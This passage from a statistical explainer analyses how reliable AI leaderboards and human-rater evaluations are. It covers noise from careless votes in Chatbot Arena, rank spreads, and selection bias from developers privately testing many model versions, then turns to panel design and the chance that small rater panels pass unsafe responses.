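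Random votes also cause a bias that more data would not remove. If A wins 58% of careful votes and 10% of all votes are random, A's overall win rate falls to 57.2% and its rating lead shrinks from 56 points to about 50. Every gap shrinks in a similar way, so the models should still rank in the same order with enough votes, but telling two close models apart takes about 23% more votes.

Careless votes are hard to identify because careful raters often disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions on five qualities, such as reasoning and organization. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, they never scored above 27 and sometimes scored below 0. A platform that discarded every unusual vote would lose many honest ones.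 Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people tend to agree more on rankings than on single answers. This only works for users who vote often, and most Arena visitors don't.

Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that combining false votes, selected prompts and copied models could raise a model by up to 45 places.

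### What Arena's rank spread fixes

Arena once gave each model a single rank: one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could share first place. Arena now gives every model a unique rank based on its score alone, together with a rank spread. For a model M, the two ends of the spread are

best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit,

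worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit.

The best rank assumes that M's true score is at the top of its interval and that every other model's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the opposite. Here is an example with three models:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 ± 6 | 1494–1506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1492 ± 4 | 1488–1496 | 2 | 1–3 |
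| C | 1484 ± 5 | 1479–1489 | 3 | 2–3 |

B's interval overlaps the other two, so B could rank first, second or third. A's lower limit of 1494 is above C's upper limit of 1489, so C can't be first and A can't be last. Under the old rule, A and B would both have ranked first and C second.

Arena also treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. That rule would tie A and C in this example, because both could be second, even though their intervals do not overlap. The intervals are the better guide to whether two particular models differ.

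For a near tie like the one between the two GPT-4 versions, the rank spread solves most of the problem. Both models would have a best rank of first, so a reader could see that their order was unsettled. Removing two votes would swap their listed ranks but leave the spreads almost unchanged.

However, removing a small number of votes can also change the spreads. Huang and colleagues repeated their search using the old interval-based ranks, which are the same as the best ranks in today's spreads. Removing 29 votes changed the group of models in first place in the Chatbot Arena data. It took 125 in Vision Arena and 160 in Webdev Arena, where a model that had been alone in first place had to share it. In Search Arena, it took only 25, fewer than the 61 needed to change the highest score, because a model joins the group as soon as the edge of its interval crosses a threshold. This kind of change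 is much less serious than a new leader, but a developer could still announce that its model was in first place.

A spread of first to third also doesn't show how likely each place is. In the example, B would be first only if its true score were near the top of its interval and A's were near the bottom. The spread can only be as good as the intervals it is based on. These cover chance variation between samples of votes, but not the distortion from careless voters or the upward error that arises when a developer picks the best-scoring of several versions.

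## How much are early scores inflated when a developer tests several versions?

If a developer tests 50 equally good versions of a model on Arena, collects 3,000 votes on each and publishes the highest score, that score will be about 14 points too high on average, even if every vote is honest. Each version's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the 50 is almost always one that is too high by chance. Statisticians call this error selection bias. It is smaller when the versions differ more in quality, because chance then has less effect on which one scores highest.

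### The highest of several noisy scores

If a developer tests two versions that both have a true score of 1500, and each gets 3,000 votes, each measured score has a standard error of 6.3 points. One might come out at 1505 and the other at 1497, and the developer publishes the 1505. The published score is too low only if both versions score below 1500, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten versions, all ten would have to score below 1500, which happens about one time in a thousand.

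If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score among N equally good versions is on average c standard errors too high, where c depends only on N.

| Versions tested | c | Inflation at 1,000 votes each (points) | At 3,000 votes | At 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 6.9 |
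| 50 | 2.25 | 24.7 | 14.3 | 7.8 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions. Going from 10 versions to 50 raises it by less than half, while cutting the votes from 3,000 to 1,000 raises it by almost three-quarters. Neighboring models in Arena's top twenty were about 2 points apart on average in mid-November, so an error of 14 points would move a model up roughly seven places.

The published 95% interval does not account for this inflation. For a single version, the whole interval lies above the true score 2.5% of the time. That rises to 22% for the best of ten equally good versions and 72% for the best of 50.

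### Luck and real differences

Developers rarely test identical versions. The candidates may differ in their training data or settings, and some will be better than others. Let s be the standard error of each score and t the standard deviation of the versions' true scores. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the highest is on average c√(s² + t²) above the average version. A fraction s²/(s² + t²) of that distance is luck, and the rest is a real difference. Multiplying gives

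inflation = c × s²/√(s² + t²),

real gain = c × t²/√(s² + t²).

With identical versions, t is 0 and the inflation is c × s, as in the table above. For 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, the two parts are:

| Standard deviation of true scores (t) | Inflation (points) | Real gain (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
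| 20 | 4.3 | 42.9 | 47.2 |

The total gain from choosing the top scorer grows as the versions become more different, but the inflation shrinks, because a version that is much better than the others doesn't need luck to win. In the last row, the developer gains 47 points by choosing the top scorer over a random version. Of these, 43 reflect Arena voters' real preference for the released model over the average version, and the other 4 would disappear with unlimited votes. Shrinkage, which moves noisy scores toward an average, uses the same split between luck and real differences to correct for selection.

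### The 27 versions before Llama 4

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under invented names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they do so, using a script to collect about 5,900 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The script asked the models to identify themselves, which disqualified the votes, so the study did not affect the ranking. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, its family of open models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten and Amazon seven.

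These counts rely on the models' answers about their origin, which can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. The answers from another 14 private models did not identify their origin, so the true counts could also be higher. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

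If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, with 3,000 votes each, the highest score would have been about 13 points too high on average. The actual inflation is unknown, because the researchers had no access to the private versions' scores. The Llama 4 launch also had a problem unrelated to sampling error. Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the version that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

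Singh and colleagues then simulated the effect of private testing. They created versions with an average true score of 1200, generated votes for them, fitted the Bradley-Terry model and recorded the highest score. The revised paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the description of the simulation and in the appendix. The second figure is probably correct, and the first may be left over from an earlier simulation that the revision replaced.

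When the best of 20 versions scores 50 points above the average, little of that lead is inflation. A lead that large requires the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per version, luck would account for about 3 of those 50 points.

For 50 identical versions at 3,000 votes, the paper's appendix calculates an inflation of 17.7 points instead of 14.3, because it replaces c with √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high for so few versions. For versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it calculates about 56 points and counts all of them as bias. From this it concludes that selection bias does not vanish even with unlimited votes, but the gap that remains is the real difference between the best version and the average one.

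### Two identical models with different scores

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Both scores had margins of about ±21 points, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes each. Two identical models with margins that wide would differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time, so the result is what ordinary sampling error predicts. That part of the leaderboard was so crowded that an error this common was enough to move a model past four others. A developer who always published the higher-scoring of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average.

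The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so Arena's voters probably do prefer the higher-scoring version, though the true difference could be much smaller or larger. A developer who had to choose a finalist without the Arena scores could easily have released the weaker one.

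### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect. It pointed out that the two copies' intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. It also objected that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance, and that this choice determined the result. LMArena estimated that scores would be inflated by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the inflation would fade as new votes came in.

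The objection about the variance is correct. Nobody outside the companies knows how much private versions differ, and in the formula above, raising t, the standard deviation of the true scores, from 5 to 20 points raises the total gain from 18 points to 47. But the two sides nearly agree on how much of the gain comes from luck. For 50 versions, the estimates are 18 points from the paper's appendix, 14 from the exact constant and 11 from LMArena. The formula also gives 11 points if t is 5, although LMArena may have reached that figure in another way.

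Both sides also accept that private testing can be useful. Singh and colleagues write that there are valid reasons to offer it, and LMArena, in a statement reported by The Decoder, called it a legitimate way to find the version people like best. But they disagree about who had access to it. LMArena said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

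They disagree mainly about whether the real gain from choosing the best version counts as a distortion. It is not a distortion for someone deciding which model to use, who will get the better version, but it is for someone judging which company builds better models. If one company publishes the best of 27 attempts and another publishes its only attempt, part of the first company's lead comes from the number of attempts. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a stronger family in this way.

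A real gain on Arena may also not carry over to other uses. Developers get prompts from Arena's visitors through private tests, and Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training on such data. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a Llama model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replied, correctly, that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that a model can improve on Arena's kind of prompts without improving elsewhere.

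In its first public response, which Willison quotes, Arena said that it publishes a score only for the version the developer releases. As Willison points out, a developer can still release whichever version scored highest. He would like a footnote beside the top model stating how many versions the developer tested and how each scored.

Readers could estimate the inflation from such a footnote. The number of versions gives c, the vote counts give s, and the spread of the scores gives √(s² + t²). For example, if a developer had tested 27 versions with 3,000 votes each, and their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the inflation would be about 2.00 × 6.34²/12, or 7 points.

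### Preliminary scores and fresh votes

Votes cast after the developer has chosen a version are free of selection bias, because the choice could not depend on them. In its 2025 reply, LMArena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for every model that it had first tested anonymously.

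Arena's April 2026 policy keeps this label but does not state how many fresh votes are needed to remove it. The policy allows every developer to test several versions before release and to withdraw them. In 2025, LMArena said it announced privately tested models after 2,000 votes; the 2026 policy sets the minimum at 1,000. The lower minimum raises the possible inflation for the best of ten equally good versions from 12 points to 17.

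How quickly the inflation fades depends on what happens to the old votes. If Arena pools them with the new ones, the remaining inflation is roughly

initial inflation × old votes/(old votes + fresh votes).

If Arena combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 fresh ones, an inflation of 14.3 points would fall only to 8.6. Reducing it to 1.4 points would take 27,000 fresh votes. If Arena instead calculates the score from the fresh votes alone, the selection bias disappears at once, but the margin of error is wider until there are as many fresh votes as old ones. The policy does not specify which method Arena uses. Arena can discard old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Its changelog records the recalculation but not the reason for it or how much the scores changed.

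Arena and its critics appear not to have measured how far scores fall on average after release. In May 2026, Arena updated the score of OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2 to reflect its full user base, but again gave no before-and-after figures. Such a change could also come from a different mix of voters. Better data may exist, since Singh and colleagues assembled 14,300 records from old leaderboards covering January 2024 to April 2025. They used the records to study which models received votes and which ones Arena retired.

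A direct test would compare each model's preliminary score with a score based only on fresh votes. With 3,000 votes in each period, the difference for one model has a standard error of 9 points. Testing about 25 privately tested models would therefore give an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of 5 points. The study would also need models that were not privately tested, to separate selection bias from changes in who votes.

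### Stopping when a score "stabilizes"

Arena lists a model once its score "stabilizes", a term the policy does not define. A score can be stable without being accurate. After 1,000 votes, the next 100 typically move a score by only about 3 points because they are a small share of the total, but the score is still typically 11 points from its true value.

Someone who waits for a score to stabilize is also deciding when to stop after seeing some of the data. This can bias the score in the same way as choosing among versions, because they pick one of many moments to read a fluctuating number. Whether it does depends on what prompts them to stop.

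A rule based only on how much the score has been moving is fairly safe. If the errors are normally distributed, the size of recent movements contains no information about whether the current average is too high or too low. A rule based on the interval's width is similarly safe, because the width depends almost entirely on the number of votes.

The bias arises when the score influences the decision to stop collecting votes. Suppose a new model is exactly as strong as a rival whose score is known. If the developer stops at 1,000 votes when the new model is ahead and otherwise continues to 2,000, the final score will be 2.2 points too high on average, and the new model will finish ahead 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. More frequent checks make the problem worse. If someone tests for a difference at the 5% level after each tenth of the votes and stops at the first significant result, two equally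 good models will appear to differ about 19% of the time.

Under Arena's policy, nobody can pause or end the test of a public model once it has begun. But a developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, so a developer who knows how the votes are going could withdraw the unlucky versions early. Arena's staff could also unintentionally bias the scores, for instance by waiting for more votes when an unknown company's model is in first place than when a famous company's is. Setting the number of votes in advance would remove this discretion. A margin of ±10 points would require about 4,600 votes.

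Arena continues to collect votes after it lists a model, so an early stop mainly affects the score at launch.

### Entering the same model more than once

Fresh votes can't solve the problem when a developer publicly enters several near-identical models and leaves them all on the leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They call these models clones and assume that a developer cares about its best position on each list that matters to it, such as the list of all models or the list of open models.

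A clone receives its own votes, so its score has its own error, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. The clone also competes with every other model, which can shift their scores slightly up or down. Hays and colleagues prove that the extra chance outweighs the shift if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, the cloned model has some chance of coming first on a list, and the developer is not already certain to win that list.

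Entering several versions of a model can greatly increase a developer's chance of ranking first. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance. With unlimited votes, extra copies would not help a model that was truly weaker than the leader, because luck would no longer affect the order.

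Hays and colleagues simulated new votes on Arena's leaderboards of 1 January 2026, treating the published scores as the true ones. Adding a single clone moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were largest on lists such as Coding and Expert, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. They mostly disappeared for the top models, which had few places left to gain and fewer close rivals. Errors in the published scores spread the models out, so the true scores are probably closer together and the real gains from cloning could be larger. The simulation counted only each model's single rank and left out Arena's rank spreads, which would show some of this uncertainty.

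Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer has to rank its own models in advance, and no model may then score higher than one that its developer ranked above it. Formally,

corrected score of a model = the lowest measured score among that model and all the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1510 and copy 2 scores 1524, the rule lowers copy 2's score to 1510. If the scores are reversed, copy 1 keeps its 1524, which it would have had without the second copy. The developer's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy offers no extra chance of a high score. Arena would not need to detect which models are clones.

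In the simulations, the rule removed nearly all the gains from cloning, although a few models could still rise by up to about two places because a clone changes the competition. The rule also brought the overall ranking closer to the true one, which often meant dozens fewer swaps between neighboring models were needed to match it. This improvement held even when developers' own rankings contained moderate mistakes.

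The rule can disadvantage developers with several similar models. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores biases the result downward, so models that a developer ranks lower will tend to score too low. Hays and colleagues prove that the largest error on the leaderboard cannot increase if every developer ranks its models correctly, but the error for an individual model still can.

Developers may also have reasons to misreport which of their models is better. A company whose closed model is slightly better than its open one might rank the open model first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't pull the open model down on the list of open models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each list, which removes this incentive but can put the same two models in different orders on different lists. Another variant ignores the developer's ranking when two models'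 intervals don't overlap, so a wrong ranking does no harm once there are enough votes.

None of these variants fully covers a leaderboard that continually accepts new models. A developer could enter a clone, wait for its score and, if it was disappointing, enter another and rank it above the first. If the developer repeated this until a clone scored well by luck, they would again be using the results to decide when to stop.

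## Is it better to add raters, prompts or ratings per prompt?

Arena's visitors choose their own prompts, but whoever runs a recruited panel must decide how many raters to hire, how many prompts to give them and how many raters should judge each prompt. To find out which of two models people prefer, adding raters who each judge different prompts usually helps a small panel most. Several ratings of the same prompt are useful mainly for learning how people disagree about it.

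### Three sources of error

Suppose R raters all judge two models' responses to the same P prompts. Each rater scores both responses, and the rating is A's score minus B's. These ratings vary for three reasons. Some raters like A more than others do, and A does better on some prompts than on others. The rest is leftover noise, such as a rater's mood or reaction to one particular response. If the variances of these three parts are u, v and w, the average rating has

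standard error = √(u/R + v/P + w/(R × P)).

For example, let u be 0.04, v be 0.09 and w be 1. With five raters and 80 prompts, there are 400 ratings, and the standard error is

√(0.04/5 + 0.09/80 + 1/400) = √(0.0080 + 0.0011 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.108.

Differences between raters are the smallest of the three variances, but because there are only five raters, they cause more than two-thirds of the average's squared standard error (0.0080 of 0.0116). Doubling either the raters or the prompts would bring the total to 800 ratings, but ten raters would lower the standard error to 0.080, compared with 0.099 for 160 prompts. With five raters, no number of additional prompts could lower it below 0.089. Doubling the prompts would be better only if the study had 11 prompts or fewer.

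A rater's general harshness cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, but only if the same rater judges both models. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested how much this matters for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). Professional translators marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems. The researchers called a method stable if all the significant differences in one study usually had the same direction in a repeat. For English to German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document about doubled the stability compared with assigning translations at random.

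Adding prompts also has limits when the judges are AI models. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analyzed 350,000 judgments by nine AI judges. On one set of prompts, a single judge needed 153 prompts to be as reliable as two judges with 30. On three other sets, no number of prompts made one judge as reliable as two judges with 30. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, which increased disagreement. When the judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, they hardly disagreed about the models, and one judge was enough. People may not be as consistent, since the two Berkeley students who judged the same Arena battles also made pairwise choices and their results still differed.

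### Why 400 ratings can contain less information than they seem to

Ratings from the same person are not independent, as in the earlier example of four raters with 2,500 votes each. An analyst who ignores this would add up the three variances, divide by 400 and get a standard error of √(1.13/400), or 0.053, half the correct figure. The 95% margin would be ±0.10 instead of ±0.21, so a lead of 0.15 would look significant when it isn't. If the two models were equally good, the analyst would find a significant difference about a third of the time instead of 5%.

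For *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) recruited 60 people to judge summaries of 100 news articles. The summaries came from four AI systems and from humans. They used the ratings to estimate how much raters and articles varied, then simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. When three raters judged every summary, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulated studies. With 60 raters, the rate was about 8%, still above the intended 5%.

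Researchers rarely reported enough to rule this problem out. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarization systems from 2017 to 2019, and only 26 fully described who judged what. In almost all of those 26, a few people judged every summary. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites an estimate that ordinary standard errors are 40% to 60% too small because they ignore differences between judges and between phrasings of a prompt. The simple example above, where the error is about 50%, falls within that range.

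Low agreement between raters does not necessarily make a comparison unreliable. Steen and Markert found agreement of only 0.22 on the coherence of individual summaries, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they split the data into halves with no raters or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. Most of the disagreement was noise that averages out over many ratings. A panel's agreement score alone can't show whether its members disagree at random or consistently prefer different models.

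### Giving each rater different prompts

The raters in the example all judge the same 80 prompts. If each judged a different set of 80, the study would cover 400 prompts with the same number of ratings. The standard error would become √(u/R + v/P + w/n), where P is now the number of different prompts and n is the number of ratings.

| Raters | Prompts per rater | Different prompts | Ratings | Standard error |
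|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80, shared | 80 | 400 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 80, separate | 400 | 400 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 40, separate | 400 | 400 | 0.082 |
| 50 | 8, separate | 400 | 400 | 0.059 |
| 400 | 1, separate | 400 | 400 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 160, shared | 160 | 800 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 80, shared | 80 | 800 | 0.080 |

With a fixed number of raters and ratings, separate prompts are always at least as good as shared ones. The gain is small here because most of the error still comes from having only five raters. Ten raters with 40 separate prompts each are almost as precise as ten raters with 80 shared prompts, although they give half as many ratings. The simple formula for independent ratings is correct only in the row with 400 raters.

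Experiments with real ratings support this. When Steen and Markert drew smaller samples from their data, giving each rater separate articles reproduced the full results at least as well as having raters share articles, and usually better. Riley and colleagues found that studies in which one translator rated each document were consistently more stable, in both language pairs, than studies in which two translators rated each document and there were half as many documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that labeling new items can be better than relabeling old ones, given a large enough budget and certain assumptions about the comparisons.

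Recruiting hundreds of raters for one prompt each is rarely practical, since every rater needs instructions and perhaps training. If preparing one rater costs as much as k ratings, the best number of separate prompts per rater is

√(k × (v + w)/u).

If k is 20 in the example, this comes to about 23 prompts. Counting preparation, eleven raters with 25 separate prompts each would cost slightly less than five raters with 80 shared prompts, and would have a standard error of 0.087 instead of 0.108.

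Repeat ratings are a better choice when prompts are scarce or hard to add. In school writing tests, every additional prompt means another essay for the student. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that one human rater needed at least four prompts per type of task to reach the target reliability, while two raters needed two prompts. Both designs use the same number of ratings per student, but the second requires half as many essays.

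### Why some studies recommend many ratings per prompt

Other researchers have concluded that each prompt, or item, needs dozens of ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that, with 1,000 items, one common measure required at least 25 raters per item, and that as many as 100 could be worthwhile. For another measure, more items were better.

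In that study, the better model is the one whose ratings are closer to people's, for example on how toxic a comment is. The researchers simulated a model A that rates as people do and a model B whose ratings are slightly distorted. The measure that needed 25 raters is the mean absolute error, which is the distance between the average human rating and the average model rating for each item, averaged over all items.

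This distance is hard to measure with few ratings per item because noise makes even a perfect model look wrong. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, A is exactly right on average, and B is 0.2 too high on every item.

| Ratings per item, from people and from each model | A's average error | B's average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
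| 100 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

With one rating per item, nearly all of the error is noise, and models A and B look the same. More ratings per item widen the measured gap between them. If the total number of ratings stays fixed, the noise in the overall score stays about the same, so the wider gap is easier to detect. The "Wins" measure counts only the items on which A is closer than B. Small changes in an item's average often don't change its winner, so for Wins, new items are more useful than more ratings per item.

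*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split on five datasets in which people sorted items into categories. For accuracy, which compares only the most common answers, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the five datasets. For a measure that compares the full distribution of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240 ratings per item. On every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for at least one measure.

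Some of these recommended designs use very few items. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, the best design for comparing full distributions used 500 ratings in total, with 80 per conversation, so it covered only about six conversations. That was enough in the simulation because model B was worse by the same proportion on every item. A real model can be much worse on one kind of prompt and equally good on the rest, and six conversations could easily miss that.

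### What counts as a repeat of the study?

The studies also disagree because the researchers made different choices about what would change if someone repeated the study.

| Study | What changes in a repeat | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Documents; the raters come from the same pool of six or seven | More documents, one rating each |
| Steen and Markert | Articles and raters | More raters, each with separate articles |
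| Homan and colleagues | Items, with unrelated raters for every item | Depends on the measure |
| Pandita, Welty and colleagues | Items and raters, with each rater's answers linked across items | More raters than the unlinked analysis suggests |

The last study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), used datasets that record which rater gave each answer. In one of them, DICES, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers simulated repeats by drawing either new raters for each conversation or one group of raters for all of them. With 1,000 ratings and mean absolute error as the metric, the best number of raters was 40 when each conversation had new raters and 100 when one group rated them all. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the best number rose from 9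 to 20.

This shift follows from the formula. When every conversation has its own raters, differences between people average out over all 1,000 ratings, however many each conversation receives. If one group rates every conversation, those differences average out only over the group's members, and getting more ratings per conversation means adding people to the group.

The exact numbers are less certain. The study tested 40, 60, 80 and 100 raters, so the best number could be above 100. The significance levels that decided between designs also came from 1,000 simulations each, which leaves an error of about half a percentage point on levels of only about 2% to 3%. It is more certain that linking each rater's answers across items made significance harder to reach on both datasets. On the social media comments, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

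In a simple comparison of two models, the benefit comes from the extra people rather than the repeat ratings. If everyone has to judge the same prompts, the best split of the 400 ratings in the first example is about 13 raters with 30 prompts each, which gives a standard error of 0.093. Giving each of those 13 raters a separate set of prompts lowers it to 0.076.

The right way to repeat an evaluation depends on how people will use the result. A company whose six translators check every new version of its system mainly needs to know whether the same six would reach the same conclusion on other documents, and Riley and colleagues' design is appropriate for that. But if the company wants to claim that professional translators in general prefer its system, the repeat has to include different translators. Riley and colleagues note that they did not test a larger pool of raters.

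Simulating repeat studies by drawing from a small pool of raters can make a poor design look stable. In Riley and colleagues' English-to-Chinese data, studies that gave most of the work to a few raters were more stable than studies that shared it equally. The researchers attribute this to the raters agreeing closely on the overall ranking but less on single documents. The small pool may also have contributed, because each half of the documents had only three raters. If one person rated each half, two simulated studies of the same documents would use the same two people one time in nine and be identical.

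### Panels of two to ten linguists

For less common languages, researchers may be able to find only two or three expert raters. DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, had AI models write sentences in ten African languages and asked linguists to rate how natural the sentences were from 1 to 7. Most languages had two or three linguists.

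To find out whether this was enough, the researchers asked ten native speakers of Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, to rate the same 400 sentences, 100 from each of four models. They then repeatedly drew a smaller panel of these raters and 50 of the sentences.

| Model | Width of 95% interval, two linguists | Width of 95% interval, four linguists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 3.91 |
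| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.60 | 2.13 |

The scale spans only 6 points, so ratings from two linguists gave almost no information about GPT-4o. Three of the ten linguists ranked it first among the four models, and two of those three gave it an average of at least 6.6. The other seven ranked it last, with averages of 1.4 or lower. The lead reviewer later explained that GPT-4o had written good Hausa, a more widely spoken language of the region, instead of Kanuri. The low ratings were therefore correct under the instructions.

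A panel of two drawn at random from these ten linguists would have a 53% chance of including at least one of the three who had ranked GPT-4o first, and a 7% chance of including only them. In a panel of three, they would have an 18% chance of being the majority. More sentences would not have helped, because each linguist made the same choice throughout. More linguists would have made the average more stable, but it would have settled near the full panel's 2.61, which describes neither group's opinion. Clearer instructions or an early check of the ratings would have solved the problem at much lower cost.

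Kanuri is an extreme case because of this misunderstanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are probably more typical, but with four linguists the interval was still more than 2 points wide. The researchers found moderate reliability for Claude with five or six linguists and 35 to 50 sentences each, but poor reliability for the GPT models even with all ten linguists.

DeRenzi and colleagues also found that in four languages, the choice of linguist explained more of the variation in ratings than the choice of model. That figure includes differences in how harshly linguists rate overall, which cancel out when comparing models if every linguist rates every model. A linguist who consistently prefers one model is a bigger problem for a ranking, but the figure does not measure such preferences.

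### How much does the choice of prompts matter?

A study with many prompts can still give a misleading result if the prompts are all of one kind. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four language models on questions in several languages, using automatic scores instead of human raters. The standard deviation of each model's score was 5 to 12 points between languages, but only about 1 point within a language when they redrew the questions and generated new answers.

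Part of this variation would not affect a ranking, because a language that is hard for every model lowers all their scores. But the order of some models depended on the language. Clarus-7B and gemma2-9B were about 9 points apart on both English and German questions, but in opposite orders, with standard errors below 2 points. Other differences were large enough that the order stayed the same. The gap between aya-expanse-8B and gemma2-9B was at least 16 points in the same direction in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Greek.

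In a study like this, adding German questions reduces the sampling error for German but not for English. The number to use in the formula is then closer to the number of languages than to the number of questions. The same applies to topics, such as programming and film recommendations.

Redrawing the prompts can change a ranking even when all the prompts are of a similar kind. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* ranked eight models by how consistently they produced the same output, again without human raters. It redrew the prompts 10,000 times, each time using the same new set for every model. The full ranking was not stable across these redraws, which clearly identified the least consistent model but not the most consistent one. Switching to an equally defensible rule for handling repeated measurements also changed the results for four of the eight models.

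### Estimating the three variances in advance

A researcher can run a small pilot before a large study, with every rater judging every prompt, then estimate the three variances and put them into the formula. Hierarchical models can produce the estimates. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends such a pilot for choosing AI judges, and researchers in educational testing have long used the method with human raters.

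A pilot can also go wrong without anyone noticing. When Anand asked AI judges to repeat their ratings, the service at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer 99.8% of the time. The judges would have appeared almost perfectly consistent if Anand had not checked the response identifiers.

The variance between raters is the hardest of the three to estimate because a pilot has few raters. In the first example, a pilot with 200 ratings would estimate the rater variance of 0.04 with a standard error of nearly 0.05, whether five people judged 40 prompts each or 20 people judged ten each, so it could easily show no difference between raters. Earlier studies of similar tasks may provide more reliable estimates than a small pilot. Without them, it is safer to spread the ratings over more people, because this prevents a large error if raters differ a lot and otherwise only adds the cost of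 recruiting.

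## How often do a few raters or prompts make an unsafe model look safe?

If 60% of the relevant population would call a response unsafe, a majority vote of three randomly chosen raters still passes it 35% of the time. Similarly, a model that gives no unsafe responses to 100 test prompts could still give unsafe responses in 3% of real uses.

### Majority votes and single objections

A panel of three passes a response if at least two members call it safe. If 40% of the population would call it safe, the chance of that is

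3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

A panel of five passes the response 32% of the time, a panel of 25 passes it 15% of the time, and a panel of about 100 passes it 2% of the time. Two separate panels of three would reach opposite verdicts on it 46% of the time.

A developer can use a stricter rule and reject a response if even one rater objects. The table shows how often a response passes under each rule.

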